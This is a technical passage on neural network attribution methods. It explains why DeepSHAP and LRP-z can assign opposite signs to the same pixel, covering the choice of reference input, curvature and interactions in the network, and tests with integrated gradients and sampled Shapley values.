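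Subtracting each grid point's mean makes a zero reference the same as a mean reference. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a synthetic benchmark from sea surface temperature anomalies, which are deviations from the normal seasonal cycle, so the average at each of its 458 grid points is zero. The same is true of the temperature maps for 2068, so the choice of reference can't explain their opposite signs.

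### Experiments with shifted inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence on the encoding into a test. They add the same constant image m to every input, then change the bias of each neuron in the first layer from b to b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ. The neuron's sum stays the same, because

Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ) + b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b.

All later layers therefore receive the same values as before. The predictions and the slope of the output with respect to each pixel also stay the same. But input×gradient changes at each pixel by mᵢ times the slope. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the same map for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

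They tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. One version received pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two versions, but input×gradient and LRP did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps with an all-zero reference, but identical maps with a black image as the reference, because the value of black shifts from 0 to −1 along with the data.

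A uniform black reference compensates for an input shift only if the shift is also uniform. When Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern of checkered boxes to every image and corrected the biases, the boxes appeared in the maps of input×gradient, LRP and integrated gradients with either reference. A background set with the same pattern in every image would avoid this because the pattern would cancel out.

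Mamalakis and colleagues applied the same idea to their circles and squares. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the frames were 0 and the background was −1, and corrected the first-layer biases of the trained network. In the shifted version of an image with one circle and two squares, LRP-z and input×gradient gave zero relevance to the bodies of all three frames and highlighted only their outlines. The outlines probably come from pixels beside the frames, which are now −1 and can affect the output. DeepSHAP's map stayed similar to the original, with relevance on the frames themselves.

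A network trained from scratch on the shifted images gave very similar results, so the artificial change to the biases wasn't responsible. The composite rule with a flat rule in the lowest layers also produced the same map for both networks, because the flat rule never uses the pixel values and everything above the first layer is identical.

Mamalakis and colleagues describe methods such as LRP-z as "ignorant to zero input". They give the example of a network that adds up the cosines of its inputs. If all inputs are zero, each one contributes cos(0) = 1 to the output, but LRP-z gives each of them zero relevance. Whether this is a mistake depends on the reference input. Each feature contributes 1 relative to a reference of π/2, where the cosine is zero, but zero is the correct answer relative to a reference of zero, because nothing has changed. It is a mistake to read that zero as meaning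 that the feature doesn't matter.

DeepSHAP can also give a pixel zero relevance just because of its value, but at a different value than LRP. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves that any method that multiplies a pixel's difference from the reference by some other factor gives zero wherever the difference is zero. It names LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as examples. Averaging over many reference inputs makes an exact zero less likely, but in a linear model, a pixel at the background mean still gets zero. The shift experiments therefore show that DeepSHAP's signs don't depend on the encoding, but not that the background set is the right reference.

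### One temperature prediction, four references

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis and colleagues kept the network, the input map and the method fixed and changed only the reference. They used 80 climate simulations for the years 1850 to 2100. The network receives a 10,512-pixel map of one year's air temperatures from one simulation and predicts that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all simulations. To do this well, it must ignore temporary fluctuations such as El Niño and pick out the warming that all simulations share. Its average error on simulations it was not trained on was 0.068 °C.

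For the year 2022 in one simulation, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with DeepSHAP and integrated gradients, using four reference maps:

| Reference map | Output for the reference | Total of the attributions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | about +15.4 °C | Mostly positive, mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Positive over much of the land and the mid-latitude oceans |
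| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Small values, mainly in the North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Negative over most of the globe |

The Himalayas are among the strongest positive regions when the reference is 1850–1880 and among the strongest negative ones when it is 2070–2100. Both signs make sense because the region helped to make 2022 warmer than the first period and cooler than the second. With the zero reference, the Himalayas matter little, because the relevance values then explain why the globe isn't at 0 °C, which is mostly due to the heat of the tropics and subtropics.

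An input can differ greatly from the reference and still get little relevance. The high latitudes warm strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but get almost no relevance. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much from year to year for the network to rely on them. The map for 2025 also contains a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific, but neither method highlights it.

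DeepSHAP and integrated gradients gave almost identical maps for each reference, so in this study the choice of reference affected the map far more than the choice between these two methods. This may not hold for larger networks. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement to the nearly linear task and to the network's simplicity, as it has only two hidden layers, with eight and five neurons.

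Mamalakis and colleagues didn't run LRP, but they note that it has a zero reference unless someone modifies it. Someone who compared an LRP map of this prediction with a DeepSHAP map that uses the 2070–2100 reference would be comparing an explanation of why the prediction is 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C with an explanation of why it is 15.4 °C rather than 18 °C. They therefore recommend comparing methods only when they share a reference, since a difference caused by the references can otherwise look like a fault in one of the methods.

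### Choosing a reference input

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Each common choice answers a different question.

| Reference | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the pixel add compared with a value of zero? | Zero may be impossible, or may itself carry information |
| Blurred copy of the image | Which fine details affect the output? | Smooth areas hardly change and get almost no attribution |
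| Mean image | Which deviations from the average affect the output? | The mean may not look like any real image |
| Single contrast case | Why this output and not the one for that case? | Chance features of the case affect the map |
| Sample of data | How does the image differ from members of a certain group? | The choice of group can decide the sign |

#### Zero

A zero reference works well when zero means that nothing is there. In images of handwritten digits, black is the background, so replacing a background pixel with black has no effect. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) contrasts these images with the photographs in the CIFAR-100 dataset, where a black pixel can be part of an eye. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) also tested small photographs and found that Shapley values fell mainly on the background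 with a zero reference, but mainly on the objects with reference colours learned from the data.

In physical data, a zero can also change how the system works. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, studied a network that models fluid flow through a porous material from a map of its permeability. Setting a cell's permeability to zero blocks the flow through it, so the Shapley values with a zero reference were concentrated in the cells around the point being explained, which control the flow into it. When absent cells instead took the map's average permeability, the whole map contributed.

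The median correlation between attributions computed with the two references was −0.24 for maps of 1,024 cells and −0.02 for a second physical system. These Shapley values came from up to 300,000 network runs per explanation, not from DeepSHAP, so errors in a backward pass can't explain the mismatch. The choice of reference made little difference to how well the attributions predicted the network's output when parts of the map were replaced, so you can't use this test to choose a reference. Stiller and colleagues recommend reporting the reference with every map and using a mean as the reference where zero is physically impossible.

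#### Blur and noise

Using a blurred copy as the reference compares each pixel with its surroundings. This suits questions about edges and texture, but a large, evenly coloured object or a smooth temperature field looks almost the same after blurring.

Random noise is also a common reference, but a poor one for interpreting the sign of the relevance. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) lists one type that draws each reference value from a normal distribution centred on the pixel's own value. The input then differs from the reference only by noise, so in a linear model a single draw gives each pixel's relevance a random sign, and the average over many draws approaches zero.

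#### Mean image

Using the mean as the reference makes the sign easy to interpret, since it shows whether the pixel's deviation from average raised or lowered the output. But the mean of thousands of photographs is a grey blur, unlike the images the network was trained on. Koenen and Wright cite avoiding this problem as an advantage of methods that average over real examples.

The reference mean can also be calculated in more than one way. Stiller and colleagues used the mean of a single map, which compares each cell with the rest of that map. A separate mean for each cell compares it with its own normal state instead. A desert cell may be hotter than the rest of the map but cooler than usual for the desert, and would then get opposite signs from the two references.

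#### Contrast case

A single contrast case is best when the question names one, as in "why was 2022 cooler than 2025?". In regression, the user may want to compare against a particular output instead of an input. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner et al., 2021) gives the example of an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. If the price is explained relative to 0, the bidders share the credit about equally, but relative to the seller's base price of 1,000, only the first bidder contributed anything.

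Users can't answer the second question with LRP just by subtracting 1,000 from the output, because this changes only the last bias. Letzgus and colleagues instead retrain the network around the chosen value, or rewrite its last layers so that it computes the same difference in a form that LRP can divide up in more detail.

A common recommendation for classifiers is a neutral reference, one for which the network favours no class. Mamalakis and colleagues think a single neutral reference should be enough for classification. But many inputs can be equally neutral, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* that picking one can bias the attributions. In the example f = 2a + b, the references (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 1) both have a logit of 1.5, but pixel a gets −0.4 with the first and +0.1 with the second.

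*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing as the neutral reference the realistic input nearest to the image on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The shortest path from the boundary to the image runs in the direction of the gradient, so each pixel's difference from the reference has the same sign as its gradient, and their product is positive.

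If the boundary in the example is at a logit of 1, the nearest point on it is (0.1, 0.8). Pixel a gets 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.4 and pixel b gets 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1. Morasso and colleagues also found all-positive values with integrated gradients on synthetic data, including simulated brain images. If every pixel is positive by construction, the sign no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, so they advise looking at the difference from the reference and the accumulated gradient separately.

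#### Sample of data

DeepSHAP normally uses a sample of real images because this avoids relying on a single image or an artificial average. The weakness is that someone has to choose the sample. If the background set in the example contained mostly dark images, with a mean of 0.2 for pixel a, that pixel would get a relevance of +0.2 instead of −0.4.

The map also depends on which classes are in the background set. If the set contains only dogs, a map for the cat logit shows what distinguishes this image from dogs. The features that all cats share largely cancel out when the set contains only cats, so the map shows how this cat differs from others. A random sample of the training data mixes both comparisons in proportion to the class frequencies. If the question is about one group, it is better to draw the background set from that group and say so in the caption.

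### Rerun DeepSHAP with LRP's reference

The direct test is to run DeepSHAP with the zero reference that LRP-z implies and see whether the sign changes. In the linear example, DeepSHAP then gives +0.6 and +0.9, the same values as LRP-z. In a network with biases or activation functions other than ReLU, the values may still differ, so it helps to compare the signs before the values.

1. **Create the reference after preprocessing.** It should be an array of zeros in the form that the network receives. A black photograph may turn into something else on the way. If the software subtracts a mean of 0.5, for example, black becomes −0.5.
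2. **Run DeepSHAP with this single reference.** Keep the image, the logit and the software settings the same. If you have already made this run while testing the code, you can reuse that map. Check the completeness error again, because the required total has changed.
3. **Try the reverse.** In a ReLU network, multiply each pixel's slope by its value minus the background mean. This is the map that LRP-z would give if the network received data with that mean subtracted.
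4. **Calculate the multipliers.** For each reference input, divide the pixel's DeepSHAP value by the pixel's difference from the reference. In the linear example, this gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the zero reference and −0.4/−0.2 = 2 for the mean. With a background set, do this for the reference inputs one at a time, since the average of the attributions can hide large differences between them.

The results separate the possible causes:

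- If DeepSHAP becomes positive with the zero reference and the multiplier keeps its sign, the disagreement comes from the comparison alone. The pixel is above zero but below its typical value, or the other way round.
- If DeepSHAP becomes positive but the multiplier also changes sign, the network responds differently to the pixel depending on the reference. The choice of reference still matters, but wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is too simple a description of what happened.
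- If DeepSHAP stays negative with the zero reference, the background set isn't needed to explain the disagreement. Look for biases, curvature or interactions between pixels.

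## Look for curvature and interactions when the references match

With an all-zero reference input, DeepSHAP may still give a pixel a negative value because the two methods measure different quantities, even though they start from the same point. LRP-z uses the slope of the logit at the full image. The Shapley value, which DeepSHAP estimates, averages the finite changes in the logit from adding the pixel to partial images, where some of the other pixels still have their reference values. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that LRP-z, input×gradient and integrated gradients from zero all have the form of an activation times the network's response to it. Shapley values do not have this form.

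A slope and an average of finite changes can have opposite signs because of curvature or interactions. With curvature, the logit may first fall and then rise as the pixel goes from zero to its actual value. With an interaction, the pixel may raise the logit when certain other pixels are present and lower it when they are absent.

### Curvature

Take a network with two pixels and the logit

f = y − x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

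In the image, x = 0.8 and y = 1, so the logit is 1 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8. With y fixed at 1, the logit depends on x as follows:

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Brightening the pixel from 0 to 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.5, and brightening it further to 0.8 raises the logit by 0.3. The net change is −0.2, but the slope at the image itself is −1 + 2 = +1.

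LRP-z gives the ReLU unit a relevance of 0.6. The unit's weighted sum is 0.3, made up of 0.8 from x and −0.5 from the bias, so x gets (0.8/0.3) × 0.6 = +1.6 and the bias gets −1.0. The direct connection gives x another −0.8, for a total of +0.8.

DeepSHAP compares the unit's sum of 0.3 with its reference sum of −0.5. The unit's output rises by 0.3 while its sum rises by 0.8, so its multiplier is 0.375. The multiplier for x is −1 + 2 × 0.375 = −0.25, which gives an attribution of −0.25 × 0.8 = −0.2.

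| Method | x | y | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | +0.8 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSHAP, zero reference | −0.2 | +1.0 | none | 0.8 |
| Exact Shapley value, zero reference | −0.2 | +1.0 | none | 0.8 |

DeepSHAP is exact here because the effect of x doesn't depend on y. Both signs describe the network correctly, because making the pixel slightly darker would lower the logit, but making it black would raise it. The signs differ for any x between 0.5 and 1. Both methods give negative values below 0.5 and positive values above 1.

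Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same pattern in a unit with a threshold of 10 and an input just above it, at 10 + ε. Input×gradient assigns 10 + ε to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is only ε. So if LRP-z assigns a large negative share to the biases, curvature is worth checking.

In a ReLU network, only the biases can make the output bend along the straight line from a zero reference to the image. Smooth activation functions such as tanh can make it bend without biases.

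Curvature can also produce the opposite signs. In a network that predicts the decade, moderate warming at a grid point may favour the 2060s, while stronger warming favours the 2070s. If the point is already quite warm, the slope of the 2060s logit may be negative, even though the point's warming since the reference has raised that logit overall. LRP-z then gives a negative value and DeepSHAP a positive one.

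### Interactions

A network with three ReLU units and no biases shows what happens when the effect of one pixel depends on another:

f = −2·ReLU(x₁) − 3·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 4·ReLU(x₂)

The image has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. The table lists the logit of every partial image for two reference inputs, (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.5).

| Pixels from the image | Input, zero reference | Logit | Input, reference (0.6, 0.5) | Logit |
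|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.8 |
| x₁ only | (0.5, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.6, 1) | 1.6 |
| both | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |

With the zero reference, adding x₁ changes the logit by −1 when x₂ is absent and by +0.5 when x₂ is present. The exact Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these changes, −0.25. With the reference (0.6, 0.5), the changes are +0.2 and −0.1, which average +0.05.

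All three units are active for the image, so the slope for x₁ is −2 + 3 = +1 and LRP-z gives x₁ a relevance of +0.5. DeepSHAP with the zero reference gives the same value because the network has no biases.

With the reference (0.6, 0.5), x₂ − x₁ rises from −0.1 to 0.5 and its unit's output rises from 0 to 0.5. That unit's multiplier is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, while the other two units have multipliers of 1. The multiplier for x₁ is therefore −2 + 3 × 0.83 = +0.5, and its attribution is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.05.

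| Method | Reference | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | zero | +0.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSHAP | zero | +0.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| Exact Shapley value | zero | −0.25 | +1.75 | 1.5 |
| DeepSHAP | (0.6, 0.5) | −0.05 | +0.75 | 0.7 |
| Exact Shapley value | (0.6, 0.5) | +0.05 | +0.65 | 0.7 |

With either reference, DeepSHAP gives x₁ the wrong sign relative to the exact Shapley value. Its attributions still sum to the correct total, so a completeness check can't reveal the error. With the zero reference, LRP-z gives x₁ the same sign as DeepSHAP, so agreement between the two maps doesn't confirm that a sign matches the Shapley value.

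In the case with the reference (0.6, 0.5), the pixel is positive in the LRP map and negative in the DeepSHAP map, but its exact Shapley value from that reference is positive. The different reference alone therefore doesn't explain the negative sign. The case is easy to misread because the pixel is above zero but below its reference value, and its multiplier is positive with both references, as in an ordinary sign change caused by a different reference.

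#### How the methods divide an interaction

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem by Harsanyi that expresses Shapley values in terms of interactions. The interaction of a group of pixels is the change they produce together, minus what smaller groups within it already account for. Each pixel's Shapley value is its individual effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

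In the three-unit network with the zero reference, x₁ alone changes the logit by −1 and x₂ alone by +1. Together they change it by 1.5, so their interaction is 1.5 − (−1) − 1 = 1.5. Shapley values split this equally between the two pixels, which gives −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for x₁ and 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 for x₂. LRP-z and DeepSHAP instead give the whole interaction to x₁, so x₁ gets −1 + 1.5 = +0.5.

The error comes from the Rescale rule. According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), this rule first finds the exact Shapley value of a hidden unit and then passes it back linearly, in proportion to each input's weighted change. With the reference (0.6, 0.5), the output of ReLU(x₂ − x₁) rises by 0.5. The weighted changes are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ gets a sixth of the rise, about 0.083. Its exact share is only 0.05, because lowering x₁ from 0.6 to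 0.5 has no effect on the unit while x₂ is still at 0.5. Multiplied by the weight of −3, this difference reverses the sign of the total.

RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's other rule, corrects only one of the two cases. It groups positive and negative changes separately and averages over the order in which the two groups are added. With the zero reference, x₁ lowers the unit's sum and x₂ raises it, so each pixel is in its own group and the rule gives the exact value of −0.25. With the reference (0.6, 0.5), both pixels raise the sum, so they are in the same group and the rule gives −0.05, as the Rescale rule does.

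Both methods can also assign zero relevance to inputs that have an effect. Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, work through a ReLU unit with weights 1, 2 and 3, a bias of −1 and inputs −1, 2 and −1. The weighted sum plus the bias is −1, so the unit is off. LRP-z gives all three inputs zero relevance, and so does DeepSHAP with a zero reference, because the unit is also off at the reference. But the unit turns on when only the second input is present, or only the first and second. Averaging each input's contribution over all six orders of adding the inputs gives exact Shapley values of about −0.17, +1.33 and −1.17.

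Deeper networks add another source of error. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for Shapley values, so combining exact values for every layer doesn't necessarily give exact values for the pixels. Li and Cui give an example of two neurons in successive layers that are never active together. No relevance should pass through both, but a layer-by-layer rule that treats them as independent still passes some on. They call the result a crude approximation for deep networks, though often good enough to give users a rough idea.

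### How large DeepSHAP's error is in practice

In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) compared DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values on a network for quantum error correction. A quantum computer can spread one logical qubit over several physical ones and use repeated check measurements to detect errors. The network uses the results of these measurements to predict whether the logical qubit has flipped. For the comparison, they used a small version with 12 input bits, which have only 4,096 subsets. They calculated the DeepSHAP and exact Shapley values for 14,000 data points, using 1,000 training samples to estimate the reference values.

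They then calculated the correlation between the Shapley values of each pair of bits across the data points. The patterns from the two methods looked similar, but DeepSHAP seemed to give more credit to pairs of bits that signal a dangerous type of fault. Bödeker and colleagues conclude that the differences don't change their interpretation and that DeepSHAP is reliable for their purpose.

This result is weak evidence about the sign of a single value. If DeepSHAP underestimated one bit's relevance by 0.1 at every data point, all correlations would stay the same, but any of that bit's true values between 0 and 0.1 would become negative. The inputs were also separate bits, not neighbouring pixels with similar values.

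A less favourable result comes from Chen, Lou and colleagues, who measured the root mean squared error on three sets of tabular data:

| Dataset | Features | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| Yeast | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 |
| TV news | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 |

FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values, had a smaller error than DeepSHAP on all three datasets. But the network being explained was HarsanyiNet, which Chen, Lou and colleagues designed so that each neuron stays at zero unless all the inputs it depends on are present. Such a network consists almost entirely of interactions, so DeepSHAP probably does better on ordinary networks. An error of 0.7 can reverse a sign only if the true value is smaller than 0.7 in magnitude, so the signs of weak attributions are the most doubtful.

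In their survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues report that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP have a higher bias than two other methods for neural networks, DASP and ShapNets. They see this as a trade-off for supporting more types of layers. In 2019, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, who introduced DASP, knew of no exhaustive test of how accurately the fast methods approximate Shapley values in deep networks. Lundberg and Lee had tested the accuracy of KernelSHAP on decision trees, but not that of DeepSHAP on neural networks.

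For images, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extended DeepSHAP to a classifier that combined a convolutional network with a set of decision trees to recognise zeros among handwritten digits. The resulting maps looked similar to those from IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, run here with 100,000 samples.

The study also removed the 10% most positive or most negative pixels and measured the change in the prediction. Removing positive pixels should lower the prediction, and removing negative ones should raise it. DeepSHAP did about as well as IME and better than KernelSHAP. This supports the signs of the strongest pixels as a group, but the test left out the weak pixels, whose signs are easiest to get wrong.

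Newer image tests mostly cover other methods. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) uses small photographs to compare FastSHAP with networks that calculate Shapley values as part of their prediction. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact Shapley values for a handwritten digit divided into an 8 by 8 grid of patches, but it tests the accuracy of KernelSHAP and two other sampling-based methods on tabular data. None of these tests, including those on bits and tabular data, shows how often DeepSHAP gives a pixel in an ordinary image network the wrong sign.

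### Partial images that never occur

An exact Shapley value isn't necessarily the right answer either, because it depends on the network's output for images unlike any in the training data. For example, replacing one pixel in a clear sky with its value from a dark reference image creates a dark dot, and convolutional layers respond strongly to such dots and their edges.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, are always equal in real images. Both are 0.2 in the reference and 0.8 in the image. The network has a unit that detects edges and counts against the class:

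f = −2·ReLU(a − b)

The logit is zero for every real image, including the reference. If only a takes its image value, there is an edge and the logit is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. If only b does, the unit stays off and the logit is zero. The exact Shapley value of a is ½ × (−1.2) + ½ × 0 = −0.6, and that of b is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.2 = +0.6. The two pixels are identical but get opposite signs because changing only a creates an edge that is in neither the image nor the reference.

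DeepSHAP and LRP-z give both pixels zero in this example because the edge unit is off in both full images. DeepSHAP can still have the problem in other cases, because its multipliers combine activity from two different images and it is meant to estimate the average over partial images.

Larger features have the same problem. Chen, Lou and colleagues give the example of a face with an eye, a nose and a mouth. Covering any one part destroys the pattern and removes its whole effect on the output. The Shapley value then divides this effect equally among the parts, even though none produces it alone.

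In physical data, a partial image may break the laws that connect the variables. Higgs and colleagues warn that for most dynamical systems, filling in features independently typically produces states the system would never reach, and that the resulting explanations may be misleading. A temperature map with one grid point from 1860 in the middle of an ocean from 2068 is an example of such a state.

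### Filling in from the pixel's own values or from its neighbours

Unlike the marginal approach, the conditional approach fills in absent pixels with values that fit the ones still present, so it avoids many unrealistic images. The choice between them can determine whether two correlated pixels have relevance of the same sign.

Suppose the logit is f = 3a − 2b, where a and b are the values of two neighbouring pixels. The data are standardised, so both pixels have a mean of zero, and their correlation is 0.9. Both are 1 in the image, so the logit is 1.

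The marginal approach replaces an absent pixel with values that average zero, so the Shapley values are +3 for a and −2 for b. DeepSHAP and LRP-z give the same values.

With the conditional approach and normally distributed data, knowing that one pixel is 1 makes the expected value of the other 0.9. The expected logit is then:

| Known pixels | Expected a | Expected b | Expected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
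| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| b only | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The Shapley value of a is now ½ × 1.2 + ½ × (1.0 − 0.7) = +0.75, and that of b is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × (1.0 − 1.2) = +0.25. Pixel b's Shapley value becomes positive because a high b makes a high a likely, and a raises the logit. It is positive whenever the correlation is above 0.8.

The marginal value of −2 therefore describes how the network uses pixel b, while the conditional value of +0.25 describes how the expected output changes when we learn the value of b.

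Strong correlations also make the marginal signs less meaningful. If the two pixels are nearly always equal, the weights 3 and −2 give almost the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5, and so fit the data almost equally well. A second training run could therefore produce a network in which both weights are positive.

A drawback of the conditional approach is that it can give credit to features the network doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi construct an example with two features, x and y, where the model calculates y² and never uses x. Both features are 5 in the explained input, which is very rare in the data. Each feature gets a conditional Shapley value of 11.25.

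They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional approach gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. Because the values were continuous, they had to decide how close two values must be to count as a match. They tried 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the attributions depended on the choice.

SHAP's terminology can hide this difference. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) defines SHAP values with a conditional expectation, but explains that the software replaces missing features with values from background samples, which is the marginal approach. If a DeepSHAP map disagrees with a SHAP map from another program, it may help to check whether the other program fills in missing features conditionally.

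### Scattered signs in deep networks

Gradient shattering, the erratic variation of slopes in deep networks, can also give individual pixels opposite signs in the two maps. The slope at a pixel is a sum over all active paths from the pixel to the logit, and each path adds the product of the weights along it. A deep network has a huge number of these paths, some positive and some negative, and their contributions mostly cancel. The small remainder depends on which neurons are active, so it can change sign from one pixel to the next.

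This noise carries directly into LRP-z's relevance values. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross note that the gradient of a highly nonlinear function gives only local information and doesn't help calculate a feature's marginal contribution. DeepSHAP replaces each neuron's slope with its average slope over a range and averages the results over the reference inputs, which removes some of the noise. But it still adds up the same paths, and every comparison involves the same image, so a larger background set can't remove all the noise.

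Noise alone could make the two maps disagree in sign at many pixels. Suppose all pixels in a patch have positive values, and their slopes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 42% of the pixels will have a negative slope. If the DeepSHAP multipliers have the same distribution but vary independently of the slopes, the two maps will have opposite signs at 49% of the pixels, even though both are positive on average across the patch.

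Summing the values over patches reduces the relative noise. For a patch of 100 pixels in this example, the expected sum is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, so the sum is negative only about 2% of the time. In real networks, the noise in neighbouring pixels is probably not independent, so patches may have to be larger. Completeness still holds because the patch sums add up to the same total as the pixel values.

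If the two maps agree after summing relevance over each region, the disagreement was probably noise. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the opposite signs in the temperature maps for 2068, because they cover whole areas.

### Test with integrated gradients from the same reference

Integrated gradients uses the average slope between the reference input and the image, so it can show whether the slope at the image is typical.

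In the curvature example, the slope for x is −1 until x reaches 0.5, which is 62.5% of the way from 0 to 0.8, and +1 for the remaining 37.5%. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, −0.25, by 0.8, which gives an attribution of −0.2, the same as DeepSHAP's. If LRP-z is positive and both integrated gradients and DeepSHAP are negative, curvature is the likely reason.

- Use the same logit and the same reference input as for DeepSHAP. With a background set, run integrated gradients from each reference and average the results. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes this as the ExpectedGradient method, which extends integrated gradients in the same way that DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT.
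- The software approximates the average with a limited number of steps. Double the number until the attributions add up to the required total and the sign no longer changes.
- Plot the slope of the doubtful pixel along the line. A single clear change of sign points to a bend in the network's response, and many rapid changes point to noise.

Integrated gradients can't detect every interaction, because it only evaluates images in which all pixels have moved the same fraction of the way from the reference to the input. In the three-unit network, it gives x₁ a relevance of +0.5 with the zero reference and −0.05 with the reference (0.6, 0.5), as DeepSHAP does. The two methods always agree in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a linear output, because each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the reference to the input. Integrated gradients provides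 a separate check only in deeper networks.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross explain that integrated gradients computes Aumann–Shapley values, a version of Shapley values for games with infinitely many players who each contribute almost nothing. They think it is unclear how well this suits inputs with a limited number of features that may each have a large effect.

### Test with sampled Shapley values on patches

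To find out whether DeepSHAP has the wrong sign, you can estimate the Shapley value directly by switching parts of the image on in random order. Patches are more practical for this than single pixels, which are too numerous and often have tiny effects. Patches also produce fewer artificial edges, since their pixels stay together.

1. Divide the image into patches, with the disputed region as one of them.
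2. Start from the reference input that DeepSHAP used. If it used a background set, pick one reference at random for each repetition.
3. Put the patches in random order and copy them from the image into the reference one at a time. Record how much the logit changes when the disputed patch is added.
4. Repeat with new random orders. The average change is the estimated Shapley value, and its standard error shows whether the sign is reliable.
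5. Compare the sign with the sum of the DeepSHAP values over the same patch.

A full map on an 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs of the network per order. If only one patch is in doubt, two runs per order are enough, one just before the patch is added and one just after.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* confirms that sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. An estimate within about two standard errors of zero needs more orders.

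Small samples can be misleading. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) compared sampled values with exact ones for a network that tells the letters X and I apart from 16 points. The rank correlation was 0.95 with 32,000 runs of the network but only 0.54 with 512. Removing each point once from the full input took 17 runs and reached 0.32, so covering the disputed patch once does not replace sampling.

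The method also works on large networks. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) applied it to ResNet-50 and eight photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each divided into 256 tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. It explained the log-odds instead of the probability. Its timing test used 100 orders per image. Choosing the orders with a Sobol sequence, which spreads them more evenly than random draws, gave the lowest estimated error for every photograph.

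With few enough patches, you can calculate the exact values without sampling. A grid of 3 by 4 patches has only 4,096 subsets, so this takes 4,096 runs for each reference input. Chen, Lou and colleagues instead selected 12 variables in the foreground of an image and kept everything else unchanged. This also takes 4,096 runs, but it measures the effect of the selected variables only when the rest of the image is present.

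For finer grids, the method of Boetius and colleagues calculates an upper and a lower bound for each Shapley value and narrows the gap between them. On the handwritten digit with 64 patches, it reached the exact values in 34 seconds on one graphics card, and the pattern was already visible after 25 seconds. Once both bounds have the same sign, the sign of the patch's Shapley value is certain. But the running time depends heavily on the network. For three of their tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, they couldn't obtain tight bounds.

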